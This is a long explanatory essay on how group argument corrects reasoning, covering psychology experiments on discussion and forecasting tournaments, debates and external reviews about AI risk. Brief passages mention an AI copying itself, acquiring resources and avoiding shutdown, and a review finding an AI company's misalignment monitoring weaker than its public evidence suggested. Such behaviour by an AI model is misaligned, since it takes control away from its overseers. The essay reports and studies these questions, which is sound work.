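Readers often miss the same flaws. Suppose that 31% of invalid arguments contain a mistake so subtle that nobody sees it, while everybody sees the mistakes in the rest. Suppose also that 57% of valid arguments convince everyone and the others convince nobody. One convinced reader then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favor of validity, but because all readers react in the same way, a hundred convinced readers provide no more evidence than one. Real readers fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

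People who read about AI risk are probably far from independent of one another. They follow many of the same authors, know the same few incidents, and often hear who else was persuaded before they read the argument. Ten converts who read the same essay and nothing from the other side may all be unaware of the same evidence that the essay left out, so one convert who already knew the opposing case well could be better evidence of the argument's strength than all ten.

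## When group discussion corrects one-sided reasoning

People who disagree can test an argument many times in a few minutes of conversation, since each can object, hear the answer and object again. Under the right conditions, a group can be far more accurate than its members are alone, even when they all argue one-sidedly. Otherwise, discussion changes little or makes people more confident in a mistake.

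### How one-sided arguers can find the right answer

Suppose three friends are working out why a car won't start. Ana blames the battery, Ben thinks the tank is empty and Carla suspects the starter motor. Ana says the car has stood in the cold all week, but Carla points out that the headlights are bright. Ben says nobody has bought petrol since Sunday, but Ana answers that an engine without fuel would still turn over, and this one is silent. That leaves the starter motor as the best explanation. None of the three was impartial, but Carla found the flaw in Ana's idea and Ana found the flaw in Ben's.

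Mercier and Sperber describe group discussion as an efficient division of labour. Each person looks for reasons on only one side, and the others, because of selective laziness, check those reasons more closely than they would their own. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), they added that people whose reasons fail have to accept or come up with better ones. Members who each hold part of a solution can also combine the parts.

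The friends had to disagree and be able to answer one another. Mercier predicts much less benefit if either condition is missing. When people who already agree talk, they produce more arguments for their shared view, and nobody examines those arguments closely. When people can't question an argument's author, their objections go unanswered, although a strong enough argument can still persuade them.

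### Four cards and a rule

The best-known evidence comes from the selection task, which Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

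Many people choose E and 4, the kinds of card mentioned in the rule. The correct choice is E and 7. An odd number behind the E would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 can't break it, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number, and the K is irrelevant because it is not a vowel.

David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 college students in 1998. Of the 32 who worked alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. Later papers quote slightly different figures for the groups. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso give 70% in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024), and Mercier and Sperber give 80%.

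Psychologists say "truth wins" when one member with the correct answer convinces the rest. This pattern alone can't explain a result this large. If each student had a 9% chance of solving the task alone, a group of five would contain at least one solver about 38% of the time (1 − 0.91⁵), and a group of six about 43%. Many of the successful groups must have worked out the answer during the discussion. Mercier and Sperber report that this is common, because several members may each be partly right and the group can keep the correct parts.

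Other researchers found smaller gains. Massolo and colleagues cite one study in which success rose from 9% for individuals to 50% for groups, and a Japanese study in which it rose from 20% to 63%. Even these gains are much larger than most people expect. In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the task, and even specialists underestimated the benefit of discussion.

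Transcripts show that most participants changed their minds only once they were thoroughly convinced that their first answer was wrong, which suggests they weren't simply copying the cleverest member. Intelligence would also be a poor guide to whom to copy, since its correlation with success on this task is only 0.33. Paying people for correct answers hardly helps, so groups don't seem to do better just because they try harder.

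Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested copying more directly with another reasoning problem. The surprising but correct answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers.

### Do people follow the argument or the most confident speaker?

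Group members could still be following whoever sounds most certain, if people with the right answer tend to be more certain. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tried to separate the effects of arguments and confidence in four experiments.

In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris solved three puzzles, including the bat-and-ball puzzle. After each puzzle they read an argument from an earlier participant. It was printed, so they heard no tone of voice, and it contained no words such as "obviously". Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases (45%). None switched in the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

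The second experiment used a different puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

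Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) changed it after reading one argument. The most confident people changed their answer about as often as the others (42% against 36%). In a control experiment, the researchers altered the puzzle so that the same argument no longer worked, and only one of 26 people with the right answer changed their mind after reading it. So people were responding to the argument's logic, not just its wording.

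The researchers also had students in Switzerland try the original puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven of the 22 groups in the analysis had at least one member who had solved it alone, and all 11 adopted that member's answer. In five of them, one person convinced others who all agreed on the wrong answer. In four, the most confident member was wrong at first. Another three groups found the answer although no member had started with it.

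Another group included someone who had solved the problem, but it rejected "yes" because, its members argued, some people, such as widowers, may be neither married nor unmarried. The researchers excluded this group because its members had understood the logic.

Students could agree with their group's answer without understanding it, so each was also given two new puzzles to solve alone. One had the same structure as the original, while the other looked similar but really was impossible to settle. Of the 55 people in the successful groups, 31 got both right. Discussion evidently taught many of them something, but up to 24 may have understood the argument only partly or simply gone along with the group.

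The last experiment, with 151 French schoolchildren aged about ten, shows that confidence can sway a group's choice. On two arithmetic puzzles, 14 of the 15 groups that included a child who had solved the puzzle gave the right answer. On a third, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, only eight of 13 such groups did, and an answer's correctness predicted the group's choice no better than the members' confidence did. The children who had solved this puzzle had good reasons, but their groups often chose a confident classmate's tempting wrong answer.

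Earlier studies had found the same thing in adults. In a 1997 experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, pairs worked on easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, seven of the 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. Aramovich and Larson found in 2013 that a lone member with the right answer sometimes kept quiet if they weren't sure of it. Other studies have reported that members who were dominant, or whom the group took to be experts, had similar influence.

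Trouche, Sander and Mercier say they deliberately looked for problems on which arguments were most likely to matter. Their results show that people can ignore confidence and judge an argument by its content, but not that people usually do so when the argument is long, hard to check, or made by a famous professor.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed group tasks on a scale from intellective to judgmental. An intellective task, such as the card problem, has an answer that people can prove correct within a shared system of logic, mathematics or language. A judgmental task, such as deciding which of two paintings is more beautiful, has no answer with a generally accepted proof.

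A problem's place on the scale depends on its demonstrability, which is how far someone can show that an answer is correct to people who share the same rules and facts. In 1986, Laughlin and his colleague Alan Ellis set out four requirements for demonstrability. The group must agree on a system of rules and have enough information. Members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

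Demonstrability therefore depends partly on who is in the group. Trouche, Sander and Mercier discuss a 1993 study in which 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after talking it over. The right answer required knowing the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed (how fast something turns), which they had presumably never learned. Children with the wrong answer could defend it with sensible arguments, and nobody could show what was wrong with those arguments. Trouche and colleagues also point out that when experts have long disagreed about the answer to a problem, ordinary people don't find one side's arguments more convincing either.

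Discussion still tends to help when an answer is harder to prove, but by less. In the studies covered by Mercier's 2016 review, on lie detection, economic and political forecasting, biology problems, medical diagnosis and judicial decisions, groups did at most about 30% better than individuals, whereas the Swiss students nearly tripled their success rate on the Linda puzzle.

Whether people will keep control of advanced AI is hard to place on Laughlin's scale. The question has a right answer, unlike a matter of taste, but nobody can demonstrate that answer today. Some smaller questions in the debate are much more demonstrable, such as whether a proof is valid or what a system did in a particular test. A discussion could settle those questions without settling the main one.

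### Being right has to matter to the people arguing

The common incentives that Mercier requires can be as simple as a shared wish for more accurate beliefs. The three friends have a common incentive because they all want the car to start. If Ben were trying to sell Carla a new starter motor, he would have no reason to give up a bad argument for buying one.

*Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) complicates this condition. The study replaced face-to-face discussion of Wason's task with competitive auctions, in which participants' interests could conflict. People learned as much as in cooperative groups and could apply what they learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to pooled information and feedback about payoffs.

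Discussion may therefore correct one-sided reasoning even among people without a common goal, if each of them gains from being right and finds out whether they were. This is often true of scientific rivals but seldom of authors arguing about AI risk, because they can gain readers or donations from a persuasive argument long before anyone learns whether its conclusion was true.

### Why hearing another opinion is not enough

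People give little weight to someone else's answer when it comes without reasons. In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed each person an estimate supposedly from another participant and let them revise their own.

The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward someone else's estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and their own. It is 0 for someone who ignores the other estimate, 0.5 for someone who settles halfway and 1 for someone who fully adopts it. Across four experiments, the average ranged from 0.16 to 0.23. A participant who guessed 60 years for Brazil and then saw an estimate of 70 would typically move to about 62. The other estimates were the correct figures, but participants had no way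 of knowing that.

On some questions, the researchers secretly swapped the labels, so that a participant's own first estimate appeared as the other person's. People who didn't notice still favoured the number they believed was theirs, moving only 22% to 39% of the way towards their real estimate. So they were not simply relying on the reasons behind their first answer, since those reasons would have supported the number they now discounted. Asking for quick answers didn't make them less cautious.

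The researchers see this caution as part of epistemic vigilance and suggest that trust or good arguments can overcome it. If so, telling people that many experts fear AI, or that many don't, will have little effect unless they trust those experts or hear their reasons. This caution is reasonable when people can't tell which strangers are reliable, but it also makes them slow to learn from strangers who are right.

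### When everyone finds the conclusion plausible

The gains from group discussion can shrink even on logic problems. Massolo and colleagues gave eight syllogisms to 239 students in Argentina, half working alone and half in groups of three to five. Participants had to say whether each conclusion followed from the premises, and only some of the conclusions were believable. The groups averaged 6.07 correct answers and the individuals 5.70.

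| Task | Correct alone | Correct in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wason's cards, Moshman and Geil | 9% | 75% |
| Wason's cards, Maciejovsky and Budescu | 9% | 50% |
| Wason's cards, Japanese study | 20% | 63% |
| Puzzle about Linda, Swiss students | 22% | 63% |
| Three arithmetic puzzles, French children | 7% to 25% | 31% to 61% |
| Syllogisms, Argentine students | 71% | 76% |

The Argentine students had less room to improve because they did well alone. But groups did worse than individuals on invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. Groups were right about 50% of the time, and individuals 61%. An example of this kind of syllogism is "No writers are actresses, and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would allow every writer to be a famous woman who doesn't act.

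The researchers suggest that people who like a conclusion look for a way to make it fit the premises. If everyone in the group does this, the group is more likely to find one, and nobody looks for a counterexample.

The evidence is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. The analysis counted the 120 students in groups as 120 separate results, but each group gave a joint answer, and there can only have been about 30 groups. Both the small overall gain and the loss on believable fallacies could be due to chance. In a second study, groups again improved only on the valid syllogisms, and their lower score on believable fallacies was not statistically significant.

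### Group polarization

When like-minded people discuss a question, they often end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. This is called group polarization, and persuasive-arguments theory attributes it to the arguments members hear.

Suppose three neighbours all lean towards banning cars from the town centre. Each knows two arguments for the ban that the others don't, and all three know the same argument against it. Each starts with two arguments for the ban and one against, and after they talk, each has six for and one against. They may have judged every argument sensibly, but the arguments they heard were a biased sample, because nobody had a reason to look for more arguments against the ban.

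Mercier and Sperber accept this explanation and cite research showing that the direction and strength of the available arguments predict how a group will shift. Psychologists have also proposed that members shift because they want to seem at least as committed as the rest of the group. Both explanations can be true, but they call for different remedies. Adding good opposing arguments should help when the group has heard a biased sample of arguments, and letting people answer in private should help when members want to seem committed.

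According to Mercier and Sperber, polarization is specific to artificial situations in which people who already agree have to debate, as on some committees. They note that discussion often brings people who disagree closer together. But like-minded people also discuss their shared beliefs without being told to, at work, at conferences and online. Staff at an organisation founded to prevent an AI catastrophe can polarize in this way, and so can engineers at a company where everyone thinks such fears are silly. Moshman, whose experiment did much to persuade people that groups reason well, also warns in a later chapter that groups can be less rational than their members.

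### How much bias helps a group?

If one-sided arguers divide the work efficiently, some myside bias might be better for a group than none. Gabriel and O'Connor (2024) tested this idea with computer simulations in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* They found that moderate bias often helped simulated groups learn, but that a stronger form could harm them.

The chapter *Confirmation Bias and Group Leaning 2* (2026) describes the basic model, in which simulated individuals try to learn which of several slot machines pays best and share their results. An open-minded group can give up on the best machine too early after a run of bad luck. Members who are slow to accept the disappointing results keep playing it and may discover that it is the best. But members who resist contrary evidence too strongly never abandon a bad machine, and the group stays divided.

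In *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd* (2023), Baccini, Christoff and colleagues simulated discussions between people who overvalue arguments for their own side, and found that small groups were more likely than large ones to reach the truth. Mercier likewise reports that real deliberation works better in groups that aren't too large, where members face one another and take turns properly. In *Mandevillian vices* (2024), the philosophers Astola, Bland and Alfano argue that a group benefits most from its members' bias when it also has an unbiased moderator.

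These simulations show that bias can help a group in principle, but they can't show that real people have the right amount of it. The researchers choose how strong the bias is, and nobody knows which setting matches a person. The slot machines also keep producing new results, so a mistaken group has many chances to correct itself, but people arguing about AI takeover mostly exchange arguments about an event that has not happened.

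### Experiments with language models

Language models might help people prepare for a discussion. In *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, de Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) propose a method based on the argumentative theory. Each person first forms an opinion without the model, so that members bring different views. The model then helps them state their case clearly, and afterwards raises objections for them to practise answering. Finally, the members argue with one another, without the model acting as judge.

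This is a proposal, not an experiment, and the evidence it cites gives reasons for caution. An earlier study by the same researchers and others found that people conformed to a smaller majority when it included a language model. Other research found that incorrect AI explanations often convince people more than correct ones, in which case discussion would no longer reliably lead a group to the correct answer. De Jong and colleagues also think that models make poor opponents in the discussion itself, because they have nothing at stake and people may defer to them.

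*Social Reasoning in Machines* (Pecher, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Bath, tests the argumentative theory by having AI models debate one another. Earlier experiments of this kind had given inconsistent results. Pecher attributes this to researchers grouping similar models and encouraging them to cooperate, which removes the disagreement that the theory requires. When the models were different enough, debate significantly improved their answers to questionnaires, even when some of them did poorly alone. Pecher concludes that the improvement came from the mechanisms that the theory describes.

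*Belief-Driven Multi-Agent Collaboration via Approximate Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Social Simulation* (2026) gives a medical example of agreement going wrong. One model settled on an obvious diagnosis, overlooking details that ruled it out, and a second model supported the mistake. In the second round, the system detected that the exchange was producing almost no new information and, as designed, made the second model more critical. The pair then reached the correct diagnosis. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the switch, so it provides little evidence of how often criticism helps.

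It is harder to say what such experiments show about people, because models learn from human writing and may imitate human argument without having the same motives. Sometimes the bias comes from the instructions. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), for example, gave models a "strong" confirmation bias by telling them to dismiss everything that contradicted their beliefs.

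Debates between models can show whether a particular way of arguing leads to better answers, which is useful to know about human groups too, but they can't show that people evolved to reason that way. If models also benefit from debate, as Pecher found, then the benefit doesn't depend on having evolved to argue.

### Conditions to check in a real debate

Anyone can check most of these conditions for a panel, a series of essays or a forecasting tournament without knowing which side is right:

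- **Disagreement.** At least one participant sincerely held the opposing view beforehand and knows its best arguments.
- **Stakes.** Participants gain from being right, or lose from being wrong, and will find out which they were.
- **Demonstrability.** They agree on what would settle the question, and those who are wrong know enough to recognise a correct answer.
- **Replies.** Each side can answer the other's objections more than once, in a group small enough for everyone to speak.
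- **Status.** Junior or unsure members state their views before the most senior or confident person speaks.
- **Movement.** Participants record their views privately before and after, so that others can see who changed their mind and which argument persuaded them.

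## What structured argument about AI risk has changed

Few exchanges about AI risk meet the conditions under which discussion corrects a group's mistakes. Researchers have twice tried to create those conditions by recruiting people who disagreed, giving them weeks or months to argue, and recording their estimates. Both times, the participants finished almost as far apart as they started. Public debates and citizens' panels provide weaker evidence about whether argument changes people's minds. Outside reviews of an AI company's safety claims have found faults in the reasoning even when the reviewers accepted the conclusion.

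### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Participants typically spent dozens of hours working through 59 questions about threats to humanity.

Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Superforecasters and experts exchanged arguments with each other only later. Like-minded groups tend to polarize, so some participants may have held firmer views when they met the other group than when they began.

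The institute could not easily pay participants for accurate forecasts about 2100, because nobody will know until then whether they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly for that reason, and because good short-term proxies are hard to find. The institute instead offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast. These bonuses rewarded participants for understanding one another but did not depend on whether their own forecasts for 2100 were accurate.

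The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included a fall in population to below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) also report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views.

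Several participants blamed the format. In the comments on the institute's announcement, one recalls waiting more than a week for feedback on a forecast and forgetting most of what they had read by the time it came. Another doubts that comment threads suit such complex topics, and a third wonders whether team loyalty made people stubborn. Participants also had a low opinion of one another's knowledge. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took recent AI progress seriously, couldn't get sceptical colleagues to look at it closely enough to understand why he disagreed. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, a sceptical participant writes that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially.

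The experts were also an unusual group, so the 3% can't be taken as the opinion of AI experts in general. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The exact size of such small probabilities also deserves little weight. In the institute's survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question used percentages and about one in 15 million when it used odds. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities, but the institute had not tested this.

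### A smaller group with a single question

In April and May 2023, the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and others in effective altruism had recommended them.

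The project lasted eight weeks and included video calls as well as written discussion. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. All participants had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three had sensibly revised their view of how society would respond, but the sceptics hadn't prompted the change.

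Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main problem, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys. The two sides also hardly changed their views even though the longer hours and video calls addressed some of the complaints about the tournament.

The two groups disagreed less than the headline figures suggest. Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and reasonably well off would not count, so the 20% isn't comparable with Christiano's "coin flip" estimate for takeover. When the researchers asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

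Both groups also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among sceptics. Some sceptics still thought the risk was far too high to accept. One said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

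### Questions that would change their minds

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most. Most of the answers were due by 2030. The researchers called a crux convergent if they expected its answer to bring the two sides closer together, and divergent if they expected it to push the sides further apart.

One of the best convergent cruxes (questions whose answers should bring the two sides closer) was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a demonstration would worry them more than any theoretical argument had. The concerned participants said they would worry less if AI kept improving for years without developing these abilities. But for a typical pair of opponents,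 the answer should narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

A question can settle a disagreement only if the two sides expect different answers but would draw the same conclusion from each answer. Suppose two people agree that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if a certain ability appears and 1% if it doesn't. One gives the ability an 80% chance of appearing and the other gives it 10%, so their overall estimates are 24% and 4%. Once they learn whether the ability has appeared, they will agree on the risk. The participants in the collaboration found no such question. In the tournament, people had agreed far more about near-term AI developments than about AI risk, so most of the dispute must have been about what those developments would mean.

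The questions that mattered most to one camp also differed from those that mattered most to the other. Concerned participants wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while sceptics wanted to know about new lethal technologies and whether AI systems had sought power in harmful ways. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better questions were with two hypothetical people:

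| | Estimate now | If the unlikely answer comes (20% chance) | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

Each of these people would change their view a lot if the answer surprised them, and if both were surprised, their views would end up quite close. But each sees only a one-in-five chance of being surprised, and the answers they think more likely would leave their views slightly further apart.

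Neither AI's economic effects over the next few years nor progress in many AI capabilities was a strong crux. Articles about AI risk often concentrate on these subjects, so two people could argue for a long time about jobs or test scores without discussing why they disagree about catastrophe.

Both groups named one more informative question: whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only for good reasons, though wanting to agree with one's friends would produce the same answer. The researchers published the work as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* in *Risk Analysis* (2025).

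### Forecasts that have come due

The answers to 38 of the tournament's short-term questions are now known. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
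| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four results are far from independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models drove them all, so together they may be little stronger evidence for the experts' view of AI progress than one alone. If they were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 in the experts' favour.

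The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute included the other subjects, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

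Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk, so a reader can't use their records to decide which camp to trust. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. But taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The superforecasters' own estimates suggest that faster AI progress would make them only slightly more worried. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much, would arrive by 2070. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that, on this assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk more than quadrupled, from 0.225%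 to 1%. But the estimate from the small group of AI experts who answered the same questions rose from 2% to 6%, so accepting the same timeline would have left the two groups further apart in percentage points. Persuading superforecasters that AI will progress faster would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement.

More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the experts at 9%.

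The institute has since set up a larger panel, LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry and the general public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025. It asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems.

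In June 2026, the panel returned for the first time to a question from its first survey in 2025, about how AI will affect society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the June survey, which also covered AGI timelines and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. Repeating questions lets the institute see whether forecasts change as AI improves. But panelists don't have to answer one another's objections, so a change in their forecasts would be better evidence of the effect of events than of argument.

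### Votes in a hall and citizens' panels

On 22 June 2023, the Munk Debates held its *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

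The opponents won because the organisers award victory to the side that gains votes. Only 3% of the audience shifted to their side according to Munk Debates (2023), or 4% according to the blog Global Nerdy.

A net change of three points could mean that only 3% of people changed their minds, or that 20% moved one way and 17% the other. People who want their side to win also have a reason to vote for the other side at the start. The speakers had no reason to concede a good point, since that might lose them votes. The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk, where nobody argued the opposing case, raised its average estimate of the risk by about six points. Both changes are small, and each was towards the side that the event favoured or that had more room to gain.

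The result of a debate can depend more on who votes than on what the speakers say. VICE's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence* describes an earlier debate in which 59% of the audience in the hall ended up supporting a motion against AI's promise and 30% opposed it, while online 40% supported it and 60% opposed it. The online figure for supporters came from only 57 votes, so the online poll is weak evidence even about the people who watched.

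Citizens' panels give people more time and let them ask questions. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) describes 60 randomly selected people who met for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe and agreed on nine messages. The messages record the group's conclusions, but not how many people changed their minds.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) measured opinions before and after a forum on AI held for Meta, and found substantial changes on some questions and none on others. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a study with a control group, which is stronger evidence that the deliberation itself changed opinions. Participants considered whether governments should use AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole, and became more supportive overall once they knew more about these uses.

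People can evidently change their minds about AI after learning and discussing the details. But they can examine a parole system, which has known rules and comparable cases, so their change of opinion is weak evidence of how they would respond to a debate over AI takeover.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence a company gives supports its conclusion. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its AI was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for the review. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

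METR (2026) published both its original review, in May 2026, and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It also promised another update if the final wording affected its opinion. AI critics and AI companies rarely arrange such follow-up when they write essays about one another.

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by then the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's report also disclosed an 11-month gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic set out its reasoning more formally for misalignment than for the other threats.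 A formal argument is easier to check because a reviewer can question each part separately.

In its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July. But it based this mainly on the models' limited ability to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

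The two organisations agree on the low rating but not on the reason for it, and the reason affects how long the rating will last. Safety that depends on alignment training might continue as models improve, but safety that depends on their limited abilities will end when they become capable enough. METR's review left the rating unchanged, but it gives people a reason to revisit the rating with each new model.

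METR's access to the withheld examples also let it weigh evidence that ordinary readers couldn't see, but Anthropic chooses what to share and has an interest in a low rating. METR depends on companies' cooperation to see such material, which could make it too gentle a reviewer, though its published criticism gives little sign of this.

### Why the two camps stayed apart

The four main cases met the conditions for group correction to different degrees:

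| Case | Real disagreement | Shared incentives | Demonstrability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament | Yes, though people first discussed the questions with their own kind | Partial: bonuses for persuading and for predicting one another | High for short-term questions, very low for 2100 |
| Adversarial collaboration | Yes, by selection | Both camps worked to explain the dispute, but nobody can soon score the main estimate | Low, apart from the cruxes due by 2030 |
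| Munk Debate | Yes on stage, while two thirds of the audience already agreed with the motion | Poor: speakers competed for votes | Very low in one evening |
| METR's October review | About the supporting evidence, hardly about the rating | Partial: Anthropic benefits from a low rating | Moderate for the evidence, lower for the overall risk |

Karger and colleagues attribute the lack of movement in the tournament partly to entrenched views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when later events were unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-term forecasts but not short-term ones. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

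The first finding has another explanation. Someone who sincerely thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses human abilities would make ordinary short-term forecasts and alarming long-term ones. The second finding is stronger evidence of bias, though people who spend their time with others who share their worries might make the same mistake even if they weigh arguments without bias. Sceptics could be just as entrenched and attract less notice, because an estimate close to zero can't look very extreme on a percentage scale.

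Different background assumptions can also sustain disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps, but sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

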